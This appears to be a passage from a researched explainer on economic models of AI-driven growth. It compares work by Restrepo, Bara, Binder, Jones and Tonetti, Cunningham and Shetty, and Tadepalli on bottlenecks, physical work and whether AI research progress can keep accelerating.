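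Once AI has taken over the bottleneck work, output is the sum of what compute produces and what people produce. Suppose compute produces 90 units and people produce 10. If compute grows 20% a year and the number of workers stays the same, output grows 18% in the first year, and its growth rate gradually approaches 20%. After ten years, compute produces 557 units and people still produce 10. Their wages haven't fallen in this example, but total output would drop by less than 2% if they stopped working.

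Restrepo therefore gives a reason why fast growth might not require AI to take over every job. But it is hard to say which jobs are supplementary. If σ were below 1 between all tasks, as in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, every task would be a bottleneck and no work would be supplementary. Restrepo also assumes that compute can reproduce all valuable work, including physical work. An AI that could only think would not meet this assumption.

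### If physical work stays hard

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops the assumption about physical work because movement is often harder to automate than mathematics. Bara cites estimates that a language model needs 10^11 to 10^13 calculations a second for a reasoning task, while a robot needs 10^15 to 10^18 for skilled handling or navigation. The paper also considers the extreme case in which no amount of compute can automate some essential physical tasks.

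In that case people keep a lasting share of income, and growth slows. If physical work has a weight β in production, Bara's formula is

growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of compute + β × growth of human physical work

where the last term includes both extra workers and improvements in their productivity. If β is one half, compute grows 20% a year and human work doesn't change, output grows about 10% a year. Restrepo's economy would grow at close to 20%.

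So in this model, even work that AI can never do only halves growth. This result is optimistic because the model assumes that σ between thinking and physical work is exactly 1. If σ were 0.5, unlimited thinking could at most double output, and growth would eventually stop unless people became more productive at physical work. The choice of σ matters more than Moravec's paradox, which Bara's title suggests is the main limit on growth.

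Bara also calculates an example in which computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. These dates aren't reliable, because he gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 calculations a *second* but uses 10^22 a *year* in the example, about 30 million times less. With the larger figure, his example would have enough computing power for the physical work in about six years. The example also includes only half a million full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would make that date later.

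### Could the same AI run robots?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could do physical work too. Mechanical engineers need to predict how objects will behave, and animators need to understand space and movement, so a system that had mastered all such jobs would have the skills to control a machine. Binder adds that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s and have since used such machines for surgery and underwater construction. In his view, the machines were always good enough but lacked a cheap and competent operator.

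The argument is strong if "every remote job" is meant literally, because operating a robot from another city is a remote job. But doing all remote work in that sense would be a much greater achievement than doing the work of programmers, accountants and lawyers. One can therefore expect AI to replace office workers soon without expecting it to replace plumbers soon afterwards.

The robots themselves may also not be good enough. If a robot with a skilled remote operator could do most physical work, companies in rich countries could already save a lot of money by hiring operators in poorer ones. Slow connections may partly explain why this is rare, but another likely reason is that robots are clumsier or more expensive than human hands.

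Binder thinks the cost of robots will not be a problem for long. A humanoid robot contains much the same parts as a car, and Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This estimate leaves out repairs, electricity and the computing power needed to control the robot.

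He then asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses official American tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself with existing technology. Its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested half of its output and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months.

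According to Binder, even robots and chips that cost ten times as much would hardly change the result. Whether robots stay within that margin depends largely on how much computing they need. Erdil and Besiroglu priced hardware that does 10^15 calculations a second at about $15,000. At the low end of Bara's range, a robot's computing hardware would cost that much, which fits easily into Binder's calculation. At the high end, it would cost $15 million, and hiring a person would be far cheaper until chips became much cheaper or software much more efficient. The high end seems unlikely for most tasks, though, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 10^15 calculations a second matches a whole human brain, which controls a body as well as thinking.

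If people still had to do a few physical tasks, Binder expects that workers who had lost other jobs would do them. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow about 20-fold before there were too few workers, assuming nearly everyone could learn the remaining tasks.

Binder's explosion would also start slowly, because the world has few robots and few of the machines needed to build them. In his simulation of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The first doubling is equivalent to growth of around 19% a year, which is extraordinary for a rich country but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. Factories might also hire more people.

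## Can growth keep accelerating while people still do some of the tasks?

Growth can keep accelerating while people still do some of the tasks, but only if their share keeps shrinking fast enough. If the same tasks stay with people permanently, growth may speed up for decades and then slow down again.

Suppose that in a very simple economy, machines do an unlimited amount of every task they can do, and workers spread evenly over the rest. If σ is 0.5, output is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the share of tasks people still do. Output is then 4 times what people could produce alone when they still do half of the tasks, and 100 times when they do a tenth.

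If people permanently keep a tenth of the tasks, the economy can therefore grow a hundredfold but no further, unless people get better at those tasks. That still leaves room for 48 years of growth at 10% a year.

Now suppose the human share halves every ten years and never reaches zero. Output can then quadruple every ten years, a steady growth rate of about 15% a year for as long as the halving continues. For growth to accelerate, each halving has to come sooner than the last, for example because a richer economy spends more on automation.

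### A fixed set of human tasks

Some tasks might stay with people however good AI becomes. The 2023 post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives legal work as an example. When DoNotPay planned to have an AI instruct a lawyer live in court, several American state bar associations threatened the company with criminal charges. Other jobs may survive because customers like dealing with people. For example, expensive buildings still employ doormen even though automatic doors are cheap.

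The post tests how much such limits matter by modifying Davidson's model of AI automation. In the original model, AI can do more tasks as training runs get larger, until it can do them all. In the modified version, automation stops permanently at a chosen share of tasks.

| Most tasks that AI can ever do | Fastest yearly growth of world output | How long growth stays at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
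| 100% | 85% | For ever |
| 99% | 81% | 63 years |
| 95% | 71% | 47 years |
| 90% | 60% | 34 years |
| 80% | 44% | 14 years |
| 60% | 23% | 10 years |
| 40% | 12% | 5 years |
| 20% | 6% | Never reaches 10% |

Growth still passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth with a limit of 80%, but not with a limit of 60%. Even at 60%, the world economy would grow faster for ten years than it ever has. In every row below the first, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which the slowest task improves.

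In most of these simulations, growth first reaches 10% in 2037 or 2038. That date depends on Davidson's 2023 assumptions about how much computing power automation requires, so how much and for how long growth accelerates is more informative than when it starts. Both depend on σ. Davidson's model uses 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. In the simple economy described above, having unlimited machines do 95% of the tasks would multiply output by more than 8,000 at σ = 0.67 but by only 72 at σ = 0.3.

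Even a 72-fold gain would allow 45 years of growth at 10% a year, or 16 years at 30%. So weak links as strong as Jones and Tonetti's don't rule out a long period of explosive growth when people keep only 5% of the tasks. If people keep 40%, the possible gain at σ = 0.3 is only 3.7-fold, which growth of 30% a year would reach in five years. How much of the possible gain an economy ever achieves depends on how quickly it automates.

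The changed model is probably too pessimistic about the remaining tasks, because it treats them all as essential. Doormen and professional athletes may keep their jobs forever, but an economy could grow enormously without more of either. Restrepo calls such work supplementary. A law that only a person may approve a new power station would slow growth much more than a preference for human doormen would.

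The post also simulates tasks that are hard but not impossible to automate. If the hardest 10% of tasks require a million times more training compute than the rest, growth peaks at 59% a year, and AI can do every task nine years after growth first reaches 10%. If half of the tasks are hard and require a billion times more, growth peaks at 37%, and the wait from 10% growth to full automation is 41 years. In some of these simulations, growth peaks before AI can do every task, so anyone waiting for full automation as the signal for explosive growth would notice it too late.

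### Improvements that run out

AI research can also speed up for a while and then slow down because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think this will probably happen, and call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model consists of two processes, each of which uses half of the computing power, and that AI can make only one of them more efficient:

| Efficiency of the process that AI improves | Efficiency of the whole | Share of computing power used by the other process | Gain for the whole from the next doubling |
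|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 80% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 89% | 6% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 94% | 3% |

The process that AI can't improve eventually uses almost all of the computing power, and then even a huge improvement to the other process hardly matters. A spurt can also end because the improved process nears a natural limit.

A spurt can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts, so an AI company that looked only at its overall rate of progress would have no warning that the spurt was about to end. It would do better to check which parts of its training are improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a change takes few resources to test, such as running a finished model more efficiently. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where a test may need a large training run. A spurt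 would resume if AI learned to improve the neglected process as well.

Progress can stall even within a single process, if AI finds the easy improvements and misses the hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a formula for this. It describes the tree mentioned earlier, on which people can reach every apple and a robot can reach only the low ones:

apples remaining = λ · e^(−h−a) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h)

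Here λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach, h is the search effort of people and a is the search effort of AI agents, with both efforts adjusted for how fast each group finds apples. The agents' effort appears only in the first term, so a company can't get the high apples picked by spending more on agents.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low, and people pick half of the remaining apples each year. After a year 50 are left, 30 low and 20 high. The company then gets AI agents, which quickly pick all the low ones:

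| Apples remaining | People only | With agents from the end of year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| End of year 1 | 50 | 20 |
| End of year 2 | 25 | 10 |
| End of year 3 | 12.5 | 5 |

The agents put the company about 1.3 years ahead, and it stays exactly that far ahead. This is a level gain. People still halve the number of apples every year.

A new generation of agents can make improvements that earlier agents couldn't, so progress jumps again. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress may still look smooth because AI companies release new models every few months. Human discoveries may also create new improvements that are easy for agents to make, an effect the formula leaves out.

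The evidence up to April 2026 mostly fits the view that AI can find the easier improvements but not the harder ones. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes through 77 records, and four of the recent ones had help from AI. Muon, a training method that came from human research, cut the time by 21% on its own, while two of the AI contributions each saved about 1%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they made training about 11% faster, which he considered a real but not groundbreaking improvement.

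The line between easy and hard tasks isn't always clear. An AI system beat the best human version of a chip program used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task thought the system used much the same strategy as the best people but carried it out better. Because each generation of models can do more, results from early 2026 are weak evidence about the limits of today's models. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates of how much work agents could handle in March 2026 range from a week of professional work to a month.

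In a second version of the model, the apples make the robot taller, just as better algorithms produce better AI agents, which can find harder improvements. Suppose the robot grows by 10 centimetres, and the apples it can now reach make it grow by another 12. At the same ratio, the next step is 14.4 centimetres, and growth accelerates without any human help. If the new apples make it grow by only 8 centimetres, the next step is 6.4, and the robot never gains more than 50 centimetres.

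Whether growth can keep accelerating therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what the agents can do now. Nobody has counted them, and the number may change as the agents advance. Progress could be fast while many such improvements are available, then stall when there are few.

### When the human share of AI research keeps shrinking

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, GovAI researcher Karthik Tadepalli models AI research in which AI takes over more and more tasks but never all of them. He separates progress in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

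The usual models assume that enough copies of a weak AI are as good as a strong one. Tadepalli argues that this is implausible for research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His definitions differ a little from everyday usage. If an AI that already writes code learns to write it better at the same cost, it has become more efficient. It becomes more capable only when it can do a task it couldn't do before.

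Human researchers set a ceiling on what AI can add. With unlimited AI labour, the most research that L human researchers can support is

research ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the outer exponent is about 2.56. Halving the human-only share therefore raises the ceiling 5.9 times. The gain is so large because the same researchers now concentrate on half as many tasks, and because there are fewer tasks left to hold up the rest.

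To get near the ceiling, a company also needs a lot of AI labour. Putting some numbers into the model gives the following amounts of research, compared with what the human researchers would do alone:

| AI labour, compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times as much | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
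| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 times human labour to an unlimited amount adds little to output, because people can't do the other half fast enough. Enabling AI to do more tasks adds nothing if it supplies only as much labour as people do, because the same AI workers are spread over more tasks.

So both kinds of progress have to be fast enough. With a fixed number of chips and researchers, AI progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

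efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The efficiency returns are r applied to how little compute AI needs to do research tasks. If they are above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the AI labour that the same chips can supply. If capability returns are above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the research ceiling. If either falls short of that threshold, it eventually slows overall growth. The growth rates all come from a period when companies were adding researchers.

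Under either condition, growth could keep accelerating while people still did 1% or 0.1% of the tasks, as long as that share kept falling.

#### How fast is the human share shrinking?

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the shrinking share left to people. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones, and that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which long tasks become rarer at a steady rate. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.

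Time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 to the end of 2025. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs. He has to leave out the larger runs because he is asking what happens with fixed computing power. On this basis, software progress alone shrinks the human-only share of AI research by about 69% a year. Over a similar period, the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

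Because every one of these numbers is uncertain, he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency alone falls short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence.

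Self-sustaining acceleration would also be slow if returns were just above 1. With returns of 1.07, if doubling all the research done so far takes 12 months, the next doubling takes 11.4 months and the tenth takes almost eight. With returns of 2.21, the top of the interval for whichever return is lower, the second doubling takes about five months and the third about two.

#### Weak points in the estimates

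The efficiency figure is the less certain one. Tadepalli averages four measurements, which give very different answers when one uses them separately:

| What the measurement covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Weight in the average | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | One half | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 2.7 times | One sixth | 1.15 |
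| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 2.5 times | One sixth | 1.07 |
| Language model improvements that work equally well at any size | 1.1 times | One sixth | 0.10 |

The bottom row is so low because most improvements in training language models have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If such improvements inherently favor large runs, better algorithms may achieve little until companies also have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which progress on a fixed stock of chips stops, however good the algorithms become. But they also suggest a less worrying explanation, that researchers looked for improvements suited to large runs because their companies' runs were getting larger.

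Counting both staff and experimental compute as research effort, rather than staff alone, lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8. In the simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning everything else combined. Progress accelerates in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

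The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns appears high enough for progress to keep accelerating, but it rests on little evidence about long tasks. Only 15 of the METR tasks behind it took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. When Tadepalli fits the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon removes only about 30% of the remaining human work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is also set to Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, returns fall to about 0.8, and progress can't keep accelerating.

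No one has measured σ between AI research tasks. Tadepalli took the value 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model, and Epoch AI had based that value on studies of machines and workers across the whole economy.

The model leaves out shortages of experimental compute, which could stop an acceleration that the model allows. It also treats an AI with far better research judgment than any person as only a more efficient worker at that task, so it would understate what the AI could do if the AI could find a completely new way to build AI systems.

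### Why the forecasts for the economy differ so much

Davidson and colleagues similarly find, in their model of several research sectors, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In the simulation described earlier, growth becomes infinite within six years. Jones and Tonetti also model a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, the machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. But growth accelerates far more slowly in their simulations.

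In the more cautious case, machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Their lead over people grows by 9.5 percentage points a year, compared with 3.6 points in the cautious version. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must keep some essential tasks. The simulation begins around 2020, when American growth didn't jump to 4.2%, so its starting date is already wrong. The time it takes for income to become infinite, about 40 years, is more useful than the end date.

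#### The pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in one number:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + x / (1 − σ)) / yearly growth of output

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. They assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that output initially grows 3% a year, including population growth. With σ at 0.3, an x of 1.7% for private business gives a Φ of about 1. An x of 4% for computers gives about 2.

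The term x/(1 − σ) also appears, in different notation, in Tadepalli's capability condition. In both models it is the rate at which the ceiling rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. One can therefore compare the assumed pace of automation directly:

| Assumption | Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time for the human share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 1.7% | 41 years |
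| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 4% | 17 years |
| Tadepalli, AI research | 69% | 7 months |

This difference explains a large part of the gap between the forecasts, but the figures measure somewhat different things. Tadepalli's figure describes what AI *could* do in one kind of work that happens mostly on computers. Jones and Tonetti's describes what businesses had actually automated, in a period when automation often meant building and installing heavy machines. A commenter on the 2023 post notes that a law firm can switch to a better AI model with a software update, while a better factory robot may take decades to reach every factory. The historical pace is probably much too slow for office work, and a halving every seven months is much too fast for construction.

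Long-run growth in the cautious simulation is also sensitive to small changes in Φ. Jones and Tonetti calculate a more exact Φ of 0.95, which implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though it barely rises this century. Their rounded figures give a Φ of 0.98, which would put the final rate above 40%, and any Φ above 1 would produce an explosion. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 with the same 1.7% would bring Φ to about 1.6, although a σ that high fits poorly with their account of past growth.

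#### The last tasks

Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation under three different assumptions about the last human tasks: machines take over all of them by some date, the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of the tasks permanently.

Long-run growth depends on what share of tasks people keep. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes even in the cautious simulation. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the outcome depends on Φ.

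But the last tasks matter later when automation is slower. In the cautious simulation, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, because the economy still has so many other tasks to automate that it doesn't yet matter whether AI can replace a kindergarten teacher. In the faster simulation, the last 3% of tasks determine within about 40 years whether growth explodes or falls back.

The six-year result from Davidson and colleagues starts with software research already fully automated, so no human task can slow that sector. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research no faster than they take over farming or retail. If AI companies automate their own research decades before anyone automates nursing or building, a model with a single pace of automation can't describe the years in between.
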